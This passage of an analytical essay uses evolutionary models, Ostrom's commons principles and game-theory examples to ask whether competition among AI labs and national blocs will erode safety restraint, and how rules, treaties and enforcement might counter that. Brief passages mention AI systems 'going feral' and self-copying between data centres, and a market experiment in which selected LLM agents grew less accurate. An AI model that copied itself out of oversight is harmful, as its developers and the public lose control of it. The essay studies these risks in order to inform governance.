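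The analogy is weakest at the beginning, because rival labs have different owners and conflicting interests from the first day, so they would need policing at a much earlier stage than bodies did. A better comparison might be the origin of complex cells, which began when one cell engulfed another, unrelated one. Their union created conflicts, which were resolved partly because offspring inherit the engulfed cell's descendants from only one parent.

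Selection among blocs is also limited because societies rarely reproduce. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that human societies therefore do not meet the conditions for a transition to a new kind of individual. He builds on the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection through reproduction from selection through growth or mere survival. Reproduction can build complex adaptations because it supplies many slightly different offspring, but societies mostly grow or persist. Competition between two or three blocs could make the better-governed one larger, but it is unlikely to produce a good inspection system by trial and error, so people would have to design one.

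McShea also objects that human groups don't nest as neatly as cells do inside organisms, because there are ties across groups. That seems true of AI, where an investor may own shares in several labs and researchers move between them.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes instead that humanity is going through such a transition now. He traces three measures over 12,000 years. The largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. The number of occupations grew from two to four at the start to thousands today. Since the first city-states, almost nobody has been able to leave society and survive independently. Nejad Kourki accepts much of this history but replies that people can depend completely on a society that cannot reproduce.

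Carmel's evidence matters for governance even if he is wrong about individuality. People have repeatedly brought independent groups under common institutions, so cooperation on a larger scale than today's is possible. But the growth of larger units is not in itself evidence that restraint will follow, because an empire can unite its subjects and use their combined strength recklessly.

### Ostrom's design principles

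The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that farmers who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by adding another cow. The usual remedies were to divide the pasture into private plots or have the state regulate it. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that the people who share a resource can also manage it themselves. Her doctoral research followed water users in southern California who eventually limited their own pumping and kept seawater out of the water table. She and her colleagues later built a database of groups around the world that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in 1990 she published eight principles that distinguished the groups that succeeded from those that failed.

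Three of these principles seem especially relevant to labs:

- **Monitoring.** Members who follow the rules must be able to detect those who don't, at fairly low cost. For labs this will be easier for some rules than for others. A new data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell how carefully a lab tested a model.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence may bring only gossip or a reminder, with severe penalties in reserve. Mild penalties work because the group could do much worse, for instance by expelling the offender. A lab might get a warning, then a fine, and finally lose its access to chips.
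- **Nested governance.** Each task belongs at the lowest level that can handle it, with coordination between levels. A lab could check its own teams, a national regulator could check the labs, and an agreement between governments could check the regulators.

The other principles are clear boundaries, benefits in proportion to contributions, a say for members in making the rules, quick and fair ways to settle disputes, and freedom to run the group without outside interference.

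Wilson and colleagues, including Ostrom, explain these principles through multilevel selection. Together, the principles leave members few ways to gain at each other's expense, so a member's best way to succeed is for the whole group to succeed. The principles therefore work mainly by suppressing competition inside the group. They are less necessary where something else already suppresses it, as among close relatives or in an emergency where cooperation brings huge benefits.

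They use the Good Behavior Game, which has features of most of the principles, to show that the principles apply beyond shared resources. A class of young children agrees on rules and splits into teams, and teams that keep misbehaviour below a limit earn small rewards. In a randomised trial in Baltimore, pupils who played the game in their first two years of school were less likely to have been suspended or diagnosed with conduct disorder by the sixth grade. The trial is good evidence that the game works in a class with a teacher, but it tested the whole package, so we can't tell from it which principles mattered.

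Another reason for caution is that Ostrom's principles don't specify which arrangements to use. She first tried to link success to particular arrangements, such as one way of monitoring, and found no pattern. A pattern appeared only when she grouped arrangements by their function. This makes sense, since a village can monitor its forest by hiring a guard or by taking turns. Similarly, a regulator who knows that labs need monitoring must still decide whether to install inspectors or rely on whistleblowers.

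*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether rules like Ostrom's can spread by selection. The simulated people harvest a renewable resource and need its energy to survive. Restrained harvesters take no more than the resource can replace, while unrestrained ones take as much as they physically can. People also inherit or copy group markers and rules about whom to keep out, whom to share with, and whether to monitor those they share with.

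When the resource was local, selection among individuals favoured over-use, but selection among groups favoured restraint and was stronger. Restrained harvesters survived, and rules like Ostrom's came to dominate. When everyone drew on one global stock, with the other settings unchanged, selection at both levels favoured over-use and the population always collapsed. This matches the two-bloc example, in which a binding rule helps only if enough of the benefit stays within the bloc that adopts it. Because the model is of harvesting, it can't show whether AI risks are more like the local resource or the global one. For risks that fall on everyone, it gives a reason to doubt that competition between blocs will favour restraint.

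### Rules and penalties for firms

Harré applies Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents. His version of the Price equation tracks average performance, π:

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(wₕ, πₕ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, πₐ)] + E[Cov(wₕ, πₐ) + Cov(wₐ, πₕ)]

W is the fitness of a group, such as a firm or department, and Π is its average performance. h marks the group's human members, a marks its AI agents, and w̄ is average fitness. A person's fitness might be promotions or decision-making authority, and an AI agent's might be how widely the firm uses it. The last bracket links the two kinds of member and is positive if, for example, the most widely used agents work with the best-performing people.

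Price's original equation is an identity, but this formula does not seem to be one. In Price's derivation, each member's fitness multiplies that member's own trait, so the terms that link people's fitness to AI performance would not appear. But the derivation would include a term for one kind of member gaining share from the other, as when AI agents replace staff. The formula is more useful as a list of relationships to measure than as an exact account of change.

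Harré adds graduated sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma to show how a rule can change behaviour. Without sanctions, two players who cooperate each get one year in jail, and two who defect, or betray each other, each get two years. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does, although both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

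The rule adds a penalty of λ × k years for defecting, where k is the player's number of past defections and λ sets the severity. If λ is 0.4, a player with three past defections faces an extra 1.2 years. Defecting then brings 1.2 years against a cooperator and 3.2 against another defector, while cooperating brings 1 and 3. Cooperation is better against either opponent whenever λ × k exceeds 1. Players who look ahead may cooperate sooner, to keep their count low. Harré also suggests letting the count fade over time, so that players aren't penalised permanently for occasional mistakes.

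This is the same remedy as a fine that cancels c, except that it takes past offences into account. Its leniency towards first offences suits a fishery, where one illegal catch does little damage, but suits AI less well if a single reckless training run could do irreversible harm. In that case, the first penalty has to be severe enough to deter, or inspectors have to step in before the run begins.

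Weak rules can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for sale. Without regulation, both invest something in safety. If the law sets a minimum for the specialist below the level the two would have reached anyway, the developer can cut its own investment, and the finished product ends up only as safe as the law requires. But in the same model, minimums set slightly above what each company would choose alone can leave both better off and the product safer. Each would have liked more safety if it could count on the other to contribute, and the law provides that assurance. A regulator therefore needs a fair idea of how careful companies already are before it sets a minimum.

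Harré then has whole sets of rules compete. A rule set's fitness is the benefit a firm gets from the behaviour the rules produce, minus the cost of monitoring, enforcing, coordinating and updating them. Rule sets spread when their fitness is above average. Central enforcement can cover a whole firm at once but is expensive. Tit-for-tat, in which each member copies what its partner did last time, needs no inspectors, but it spreads slowly and members bear the losses from retaliating. A mix of a few central rules and local habits within them may do best.

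Because only benefits to the firm count in this process, it would favour rules that stop AI agents from hurting the firm that uses them. It would favour rules that protect the public at the firm's expense only if someone outside the firm makes it pay for the harm.

Some of Harré's proposed policies would do that. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, he proposes changing taxes and research subsidies to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, steering research careers in the same direction, and strengthening democratic oversight through independent audits and antitrust law. He also mentions liability for harm and government purchasing that rewards better systems. These measures mainly concern jobs and the distribution of power, but liability and purchasing rules could also make safety restraint less of a competitive disadvantage, by making careless labs pay for damage or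 giving careful ones more customers. Harré would combine such national policies with rules that users write for themselves, and let several jurisdictions try different approaches, partly because dispersed authority is harder for one interest group to capture.

### Keeping groups apart

Letting jurisdictions differ also preserves the variation that selection between groups needs. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* simulates people who either use AI to support their own work or let AI do it for them. The supportive use spread only if people learned almost entirely from their own group. This is because letting AI do the work improves average results in each generation but makes them more alike. Since people learn from the most skilled member of their group, a group with fewer exceptional members improves more slowly in the long run. Of two separate populations compared,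 the one that used AI only for support started behind and overtook the other after 18 generations.

Boundaries between groups give this advantage time to appear. In one run, 1,000 people in three groups copied members of their own group 85 per cent of the time when choosing how to use AI. Supportive use slowly spread through all three groups, although 85 per cent is below the threshold the study found when it tested a wider range of settings. The study therefore recommends preserving a variety of AI models and the boundaries between organisations.

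The study is about culture and creative variety, not safety, and its assumptions have little quantitative evidence behind them. Its timing problem also applies to labs. If restraint reduces a lab's sales this year but builds trust over ten years, labs that can see their competitors' sales may abandon it before they benefit. A bloc that shields its labs from outside competition gives restraint more time to build trust. But the protection can't be complete, because supportive use spread in the simulation partly through outsiders who copied it. And a protected lab might just as easily become lazy.

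### Who enforces the rules?

Every policy in the two-bloc example assumes that someone will enforce it. Enforcement takes resources from whoever does it, but the whole group benefits, so it raises the same problem as restraint. If a lab's engineers spend time auditing rivals, they have less time for its own products, yet labs that leave the auditing to others get the same protection. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that rewards and punishments make cooperation easy to explain but then need explaining themselves. They think that in most cases this again requires selection between groups.

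One possible solution is to punish those who fail to punish. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which models the principles that guide AI systems as preferences that can evolve, finds that this recursive altruistic enforcement is not stochastically evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that it does not stay common when small random changes keep disturbing the population. It also notes that selection between human groups may still favour punishment that disadvantages the punisher, because punishment sustains cooperation and cooperation helps the group grow. AI systems that serve humans lack this advantage, since what they give people does not help them multiply. A bloc of labs could be in a similar position if it enforces restraint mainly for the benefit of outsiders, because enforcement would not help the bloc grow.

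But enforcement can take little effort and can serve the enforcer's own interests. Wilson and colleagues point out that human groups can easily impose severe penalties on an offender, since expulsion may need no more than a shared decision. In Harré's account, Maine lobster fishers defend their harbour's territory first with a verbal warning, then by interfering with an intruder's traps, then by destroying gear, and finally by shutting the offender out. This protects their own catch as well as their neighbours'. Restrained labs would also have a selfish reason to expose a cheat that is gaining 0.2 on them. They might copy the cheat instead, though, and a lab that does report a rival may be making a false accusation for commercial reasons.

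A government avoids part of the problem by paying inspectors out of taxes, so no single lab bears the cost. It may also regulate for reasons unrelated to competition, such as voters' fears, so the rules can begin without selection. But selection still affects whether the rules last if the government worries about falling behind other countries.

The two-bloc example suggests how much growth a government could give up to enforce a rule. With three restrained labs out of four, bloc A grew by 1.30. With a binding rule it grows by 1.40, so in the first period the rule leaves the bloc better off only if enforcement reduces growth by less than 0.1. If the reduction is less than 0.4, the bloc still outgrows an unrestrained bloc B. Both limits assume that the whole benefit stays in bloc A. If only half of it does and labs everywhere share the rest, the limit for outgrowing bloc B falls from 0.4 to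 0.1. If less than a third does, bloc A grows more slowly than bloc B even when enforcement doesn't reduce growth at all.

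## The case that selection cannot produce worldwide restraint

Caution in one country can protect people in every other. If a lab withholds a model that could help someone engineer a pandemic, its rivals abroad benefit as much as its neighbours do. A bloc that provides such protection gains no advantage over other blocs by doing so, so competition between blocs does not spread the restraint. Selection at a higher level might, but the next level up is the whole world, which has no competitors.

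### The population structure problem

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, call this the population structure problem. Their subject is the environment, and they ask whether societies can evolve the laws and technology needed to look after a whole planet. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the very long term, competition among groups drives human evolution, because groups with better tools and institutions grow and spread. This process needs a population of groups.
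2. Managing a planet takes a complex set of worldwide laws and technical systems. Selection could build these up if it acted on a population of worldwide societies.
3. Rules for protecting a resource tend to appear only after a society has grown to the resource's scale. Strong fines for pollution, for instance, are more common within nations than between them.
4. In the meantime, smaller groups compete on the same planet. Their competition favours traits for extracting resources and beating rivals, which limits how far they will cooperate.

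Selection could therefore produce good planetary management only if many societies each controlled their own planet, and we have, as they put it, "only one patch". Waring makes the argument more plainly in a 2024 Nautilus interview, *Evolution Led Humans into a Trap*. Irrigation systems became sophisticated over a very long time because some groups copied and improved on what others had built. No neighbouring planet has tried to manage its atmosphere, so we have no earlier mistakes to learn from and must succeed at the first attempt.

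Waring and colleagues do not apply this argument to AI, but doing so seems reasonable for harms that cross borders. A worldwide limit on dangerous training runs would resemble a limit on carbon emissions, since everyone would benefit but only those who complied would have to give something up. The lack of a second attempt may matter more for AI, because an AI disaster could be sudden, while warming builds up over decades and people can measure it. However, a worldwide AI rule would have far fewer organisations to bind, because only a few labs train frontier models, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

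### The two blocs when the benefit is worldwide

The two-bloc example shows the problem in numbers. There are still eight labs, four of them restrained, with b at 0.6 and c at 0.2. But the benefit now depends on restraint across the whole world:

fitness = 1 + b × (restrained share of all labs) − c (only if the lab is restrained)

The result is the same as when bloc A's binding rule benefited labs everywhere, but it now holds however the restrained labs are spread between the blocs. Restrained labs grow by a factor of 1.1 and unrestrained ones by 1.3, so the restrained share falls from 50 per cent to about 45.8 per cent in one period. If no lab changes its policy, the share falls to about 14 per cent after ten periods. The industry's average growth factor drops from 1.2 to about 1.05 over those ten periods, although every lab would have grown by a factor of 1.4 if all of them had been restrained.

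In the Price equation, b drops out because it adds the same amount to every lab's fitness, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. This leaves −c × V, or −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05. Dividing by the average growth of 1.2 gives the fall of 4.2 percentage points.

Assortment no longer helps either. With three restrained labs in bloc A and one in bloc B, as in the original example, the between-bloc term drops from +0.025 to −0.0125.

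A larger b cannot reverse the fall, because unrestrained labs would receive it too, even if it stood for the survival of humanity. If b were 6 instead of 0.6, restraint would drop to 48.7 per cent instead of 45.8. The decline is slower only because a gap of 0.2 matters less when every lab is growing fast.

This would change if blocs A and B were separate planets, because each would keep the benefit of its own restraint. A rule binding every lab on planet A would raise the restrained share from 50 to 58.3 per cent, as it did when the benefit stayed inside each bloc.

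### No outsiders

Humanity as a whole also has no outside group to compete with. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolution of the polycrisis* that competition between groups has been an important reason why people cooperate in ever larger societies. They expect worldwide cooperation, which lacks this pressure, to be less stable than cooperation within smaller groups. They call the result the "division" trap, in which unstable cooperation leaves the world stuck in international conflict.

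Division is one of 14 traps on their list, which also includes weapons from technological arms races and automated systems that stop serving human needs. They rated nuclear weapons as in the final phase, where escape is very hard, and AI and robotics as one or two phases earlier. The list came from workshops at a research centre in Stockholm, and three of the researchers did most of the rating, using data, published studies and their own judgement. The list and ratings are organised expert opinion, so they can't show that the lack of an out-group has caused any particular failure of cooperation.

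As a remedy, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people could unite against a common enemy, such as the hostility of outer space. Fear of an uncontrolled AI might work better because it is more immediate. A shared danger can give people a reason to feel united, as a rival group does. But a rival group also outcompetes groups that fail to unite, whereas a disaster that hits everyone leaves no better-organised world to take over.

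### Growing cooperation or growing conflict

Waring and colleagues describe two possible futures. On path A, societies voluntarily cooperate more and build worldwide institutions to solve shared problems. On path B, they compete more and more directly for resources. They first refuse to cooperate on worldwide rules, then fight over the resources themselves, and may end up at war. Path B reinforces itself because war favours aggressive, expansionist societies and destructive technologies, as when the Second World War and the Cold War drove the development of nuclear weapons.

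They want path A but think selection favours path B, because selection among groups works against cooperation between them, and because there is only one world, so better and worse worldwide institutions cannot compete. They also admit that there is too little evidence to judge how realistic path B is, and that countless other paths are possible. In an AI version of path B, governments might first refuse to share safety research, then cut off each other's chip supplies, and finally attack data centres.

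Selection may also act at different speeds on nations and companies. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, each with a generation time of about 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. More than twelve generations of companies therefore pass in one generation of nations. The researchers expect companies to adapt much faster than nations, both through selection and by learning from each other.

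Companies and nations may also adapt in different directions. A nation has a territory, so selection should at least favour looking after the resources inside it. A company can move, so selection should favour acquiring resources even if this does harm elsewhere or later. AI labs seem closer to the second case, because they can sell worldwide without bearing most of the damage their models do. But we can infer little from the figure of 300 million about the speed of selection among frontier labs, because there are so few of them.

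Waring and colleagues compare carbon emissions with measures of success and conclude that selection is probably already favouring higher emissions over restraint, among both nations and corporations. Nations with higher emissions per person score higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and large corporations with higher emissions have higher revenue. The corporate figures are weak support for this conclusion, because they compare total emissions with total revenue, and a bigger company will usually have more of both. A fairer test would follow companies of similar size and check whether those with higher emissions grew faster.

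### Cooperation at home, hostility abroad

Selection between groups can make the worldwide problem worse even where it works well. Hendrycks warns that it makes groups kinder to their own members and more vicious to others.

Choi and Bowles (2007) modelled how this combination could evolve in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 people, roughly matching hunter-gatherers of the late Ice Age. Each person is either altruistic, meaning they help the group at a loss to themselves, or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with tolerant outsiders. Parochial people give up this gain and make hostile encounters more likely. Only parochial altruists fight, because fighting requires both hostility to outsiders and willingness to risk death for the group.

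Within each group, selection works against altruism and hostility, since both reduce a person's own success. But a group with many more fighters than its neighbour is likely to attack and win, and its offspring then replace the dead on the losing side. The two traits could spread only together. Over very long runs, the simulated population spent most of its time either with a majority of parochial altruists and frequent wars, or with a majority of tolerant, selfish people and rare wars. It occasionally switched between these states quite abruptly.

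Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and live peacefully with others, were rare in both conditions. Worldwide restraint seems to need the equivalent, blocs that control their own labs without treating other blocs as enemies. The model may understate how common tolerant altruists could become, because Choi and Bowles deliberately left out other ways for altruism to spread. In their simulation, altruistic groups could grow only by conquest, and people did not choose to move to better groups.

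Real people also look less parochial than those in the model. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible, but that a cultural version, in which conflict changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations, is still open. In their five studies, 1,121 participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and an outsider.

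In one of these studies, fans of two rival German football clubs could give up money to help their own side and hurt the other. Generosity towards their own side and bias against the rivals each helped predict who would do so, as the theory assumes. But the more generous fans tended to be less biased. The most common combination, found in 43 per cent of measurements across all five studies, was generosity with equal treatment of both groups. The same people could be more biased against one out-group than another, which the existing models did not predict. So hostility to outsiders seems to depend partly on who the outsiders are, and a government might be able to reduce it towards a particular rival.

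These findings are about individuals, so applying them to blocs of AI labs is an inference. Rivalry with another bloc may help a government get its labs to cooperate, but it gives the government the most reason to want cooperation that strengthens the bloc, such as sharing chips or protecting each other's models from theft. Delaying a model to protect people in the rival bloc would be much harder to justify.

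### Should a nation race because others do?

Some people conclude from this that a nation should not slow down while its rivals are racing. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace, President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", had put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

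The American and Chinese governments each saw the proposed AI slowdown as helping the other. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), China promotes international cooperation on AI but objects to treating AI as a contest that China must not win.

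None of these politicians appeals to evolutionary theory, but it can seem to support them. If restraint loses ground whatever other countries do, and no competition among worlds will ever reward it, a nation that restrains itself only lets a less careful one shape the future. But this argument infers what a government should do from what selection favours. Waring and colleagues start from similar premises and conclude the opposite, that people should build worldwide governance because selection won't produce it.

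The example shows what the racing argument depends on. Suppose that each bloc decides as a whole and that the benefit of restraint is worldwide, with b still 0.6 and c still 0.2. The blocs then grow by these factors:

| | Bloc B is restrained | Bloc B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A is restrained** | A: 1.4, B: 1.4 | A: 1.1, B: 1.3 |
| **Bloc A races** | A: 1.3, B: 1.1 | A: 1.0, B: 1.0 |

Whatever bloc B does, bloc A grows 0.1 faster if it is restrained. Its four labs are half the industry, so their restraint adds 0.3 to every lab's growth and takes only 0.2 from their own. Bloc B's labs gain the same 0.3, and bloc A's restraint takes nothing from them, so it always slows bloc A by 0.2 relative to bloc B. A government that cares about its own growth should choose restraint even if it acts alone, and one that cares only about being ahead should race.

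With other numbers, racing can be the better choice on both counts. If b were below 0.4, or if the world had four equal blocs instead of two, a bloc that restrained itself alone would get back less than it gave up, and would have to weigh that loss against whatever safety its restraint provided.

"Whoever wins AI wins" amounts to the claim that only rank matters. That could be true if advanced AI gave its first owner an unbeatable military advantage, but not if it caused a disaster that killed the winner too. Even a government that cares only about rank can show some restraint if it has a lead. A country six months ahead could delay for three months and still be in front, unless its rival sped up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took roughly this position when he led the call for a slower pace. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second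 priority?* (2026), he would have the United States slow down only as far as it could without letting China catch up.

### Foresight and treaties

The other conclusion is that people will have to design worldwide rules and uphold them against selection. Waring and colleagues think that worldwide environmental institutions will have to arise without the help of selection among groups, and even "in spite of it". But they acknowledge that existing models of cultural evolution leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more easily than the models predict. Countries have already agreed on worldwide environmental laws, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without any competition among planets.

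A treaty, like the law that bound bloc A's labs, first works through transmission, so it does not require competition among worlds. Full compliance also leaves no variation for selection to act on. If all eight labs in the example are restrained, V is zero and selection cannot reduce restraint.

Selection returns if a bloc abandons the treaty. If bloc B leaves, it grows by 1.3 while bloc A grows by 1.1, and other governments may notice which did better. The remaining members could remove this advantage by imposing penalties worth 0.2 of growth, perhaps through tariffs or by refusing to sell chips. For climate change, Waring and colleagues suggest similar tools, such as carbon tariffs and clubs of countries that adopt a common policy. They would use treaties to change what selection favours among nations, and market regulation to do the same among companies.

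Selection works poorly with few groups because there are few alternatives to select among. But the small number of nations may be an advantage for negotiation, which gets easier when fewer governments have to agree. A large bloc also gets back more of the benefit of its own restraint, as bloc A does in the table.

Some parts of a worldwide system can also be tried and improved before the whole world adopts them. One country can try a way of inspecting labs, others can copy or improve it, and a treaty can then adopt the version that worked best. Two rivals could test a method for checking each other's data centres before asking other countries to accept it. But the treaty as a whole would still be new, and a flaw might be discovered only when the treaty failed.

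Waring and colleagues also recommend tackling worldwide problems one at a time. Limiting climate change takes far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single society. By the same reasoning, governments could agree to stop models from helping to make biological weapons without agreeing on everything else about AI. Politics may delay even that agreement. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers worldwide cooperation unlikely before a major incident. If that is right, governments may act too late for foresight to help much.

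### Wright's case for global governance

The journalist Robert Wright thinks that racing cannot make a nation safe. In Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* interview (2026), he gives the examples of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon and a hacking program that copies itself between data centres. Because neither threat would stop at a border, a country has to know that nobody elsewhere is developing certain kinds of AI. It therefore needs international agreements, however good its own laws are.

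He also argues that the last stage of a race would be especially dangerous. If two nuclear powers both believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will let its owner dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to attack before its rival builds it, even if the belief is false. "Whoever wins AI wins" is therefore an argument against racing, because the more firmly both sides believe it, the more likely the side that is behind is to start a war.

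Wright prefers "global governance" to "world government" because he wants to keep power as decentralised as possible, and he thinks the United States and China could do a lot between themselves. He worries that if a world government became totalitarian, no competitor would be left to challenge it. This worry and the population structure problem both arise because there is only one planet. Competition between nations makes worldwide restraint harder, but it also protects people against a single bad regime.

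Wright's interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, objects that even people very hostile to China would welcome cooperation if it were possible, and that the question is whether institutions can make it rational for both sides to comply. Wright expects inspections to be harder than they were for nuclear weapons, and wants to supplement them with what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge that countries gain about each other by trading and staying on good terms. He also wants people to get better at seeing their own country as others see it, and recommends meditation as one way to learn this.

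This doesn't fully answer Rozenshtein, since bloc B could understand bloc A perfectly and still gain 0.2 on it by leaving a treaty. But it could make that gain matter less. Wright doubts the common American assumption that China aims to make other countries adopt its political system. A government that stopped fearing domination would have less reason to care about rank. In the example, a bloc that cares only about its own growth stays in the treaty even if there is no penalty for leaving, because leaving would cut its growth from 1.4 to 1.3.

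## The case that labs and nations are not evolving populations

The handful of labs and two or three blocs in the AI race look very different from a population of bacteria. Labs have directors who follow the news, hire each other's staff and sometimes ask governments for rules. Most labs have never produced anything like offspring. Sceptics of evolutionary arguments about AI think these differences matter because many familiar conclusions about natural selection hold only for processes with much less foresight than the AI race.

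### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets them, and so does competition between products in a market. To tell such cases apart, they use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that populations have to different degrees. They include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident, and whether small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness or sudden jumps.

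Populations that score well on most dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and the rest are marginal. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies as marginal because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they reproduce but do not mutate.

Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process from above. The more that planning and understanding shape a process, the less Darwinian it is. People can design new variants instead of waiting for random ones, and they can choose which variants to keep. Choosing which to keep matters more, as dog breeding shows. Breeders often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, yet this ruthless selection produced animals that are mostly meek and obedient.

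Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks overlooks this. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, and then expects them to become selfish, which is what blind selection tends to produce. But people decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing over many generations, the result could be very dangerous.

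### What carries over to labs

The argument about selfishness does not apply to labs, because the case that competition erodes restraint requires only that restrained labs fall behind. Labs also have no breeder, since nobody controls which labs grow in the way that a developer controls which of its models it releases. Customers, investors and governments each influence part of the outcome for their own reasons. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended, even though every participant is thinking ahead.

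Their strongest evidence against a race to the bottom comes from other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards in nuclear power rose for decades, although its critics had predicted that competition would erode them. Competition can therefore reward caution where customers, courts or regulators punish carelessness.

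Airline passengers, however, bear the risk of a crash themselves. A company that buys an AI coding assistant bears only a tiny part of the risk that the same model will help a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay extra to prevent this. Also, an airline that wins passengers with its safety record gives nothing up, so its caution is not restraint. Boudry and Friederich themselves say regulation may work less well for AI, because AI can cause harm in many more ways than a reactor can and engineers understand much less about why it behaves as it does.

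In a plain-language summary of the argument, Boudry extends it to nations, saying that even hostile governments would not want AI that could turn against its makers. He also concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products. The argument that competition punishes restraint rests mostly on that point, because a government can sincerely want obedient AI and still skip the tests that would show whether its AI is obedient.

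Other parts of the critique apply fully to labs. Labs mostly grow or shrink rather than reproduce, and the few that have something like offspring are poor examples of heredity. For instance, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. A lab founded to be different from an older one does not inherit the older lab's policies the way a bacterium inherits its genes.

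Practices also spread between rivals. Boudry and Friederich note that companies often build on each other's products, especially when some publish their models openly. This tangles the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. If a restrained lab develops a cheap and useful safety test, its rivals may be using it within months. The difference between the labs would then disappear before it could affect their growth. Copying can just as easily spread the habit of skipping a test.

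Finally, people can see a bad outcome coming and negotiate to avoid it, as the heads of several AI companies tried to do in 2026. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson distinguish "agentic" forces, in which decisions shape what spreads, from the blind forces of chance and natural selection. They consider the agentic forces quite important by comparison, and think the multilevel framework of Waring and colleagues underemphasises the distinction. This criticism carries weight because Richerson and Boyd helped found the modern study of cultural evolution.

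In their account, war involves both kinds of force. Leaders choose to fight, but the outcome has a strong element of natural selection. After the two world wars, governments created the League of Nations and then the United Nations to avoid that process, with some success. The AI race seems to be a similar mixture, since each lab chooses its own safety policy but none chooses which lab ends up ahead.

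### Few labs and little time

Luck averages out across billions of cells in a flask, but it may not across five labs. A lab can lose a third of its market because its best researchers quit or a data centre opens late. If that lab is the most restrained one, average restraint falls even though restraint did not cause the loss. Richerson and colleagues note that in small populations even harmful variants can become more common by chance.

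Suppose an industry has three labs and restraint has no effect on growth. The labs can be ranked by growth in six ways, and in one of them the most restrained lab grows slowest and the least restrained grows fastest. Luck alone would therefore produce what looks like perfect selection against restraint one time in six. With five labs the chance drops to one in 120, but real data rarely show such a perfect ordering. Watching the same labs for longer helps less than it might seem, because a lab with a rich parent company will have that advantage every year.

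A long record of success can also be misleading. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and anyone who saw only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill. Similarly, we can't infer from one lab's long lead that its safety policy, strict or lax, caused it.

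The frontier labs have also not yet been through one typical generation of companies. Waring and colleagues estimate that companies last less than 20 years on average, and OpenAI was founded only in 2015. Selection can still act on the labs, since market shares shift every year, but so far there have been few chances for one kind of lab to replace another.

A small population can evolve quickly if replacement is frequent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In one market, the agents earned a fixed sum for any answer, right or wrong, but paid for every token (fragment of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of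 a successful agent's.

Over ten runs of this market, accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent on average. Accuracy did not affect payment, but it fell because agents that wrote less also tended to get the answer wrong. The agents could not have planned this, since they did not know the payment rule and received no feedback. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. Restraint might decline in a similar way if customers paid only for early access to new models, because safety testing delays release. This could happen even if customers had no objection to the testing itself.

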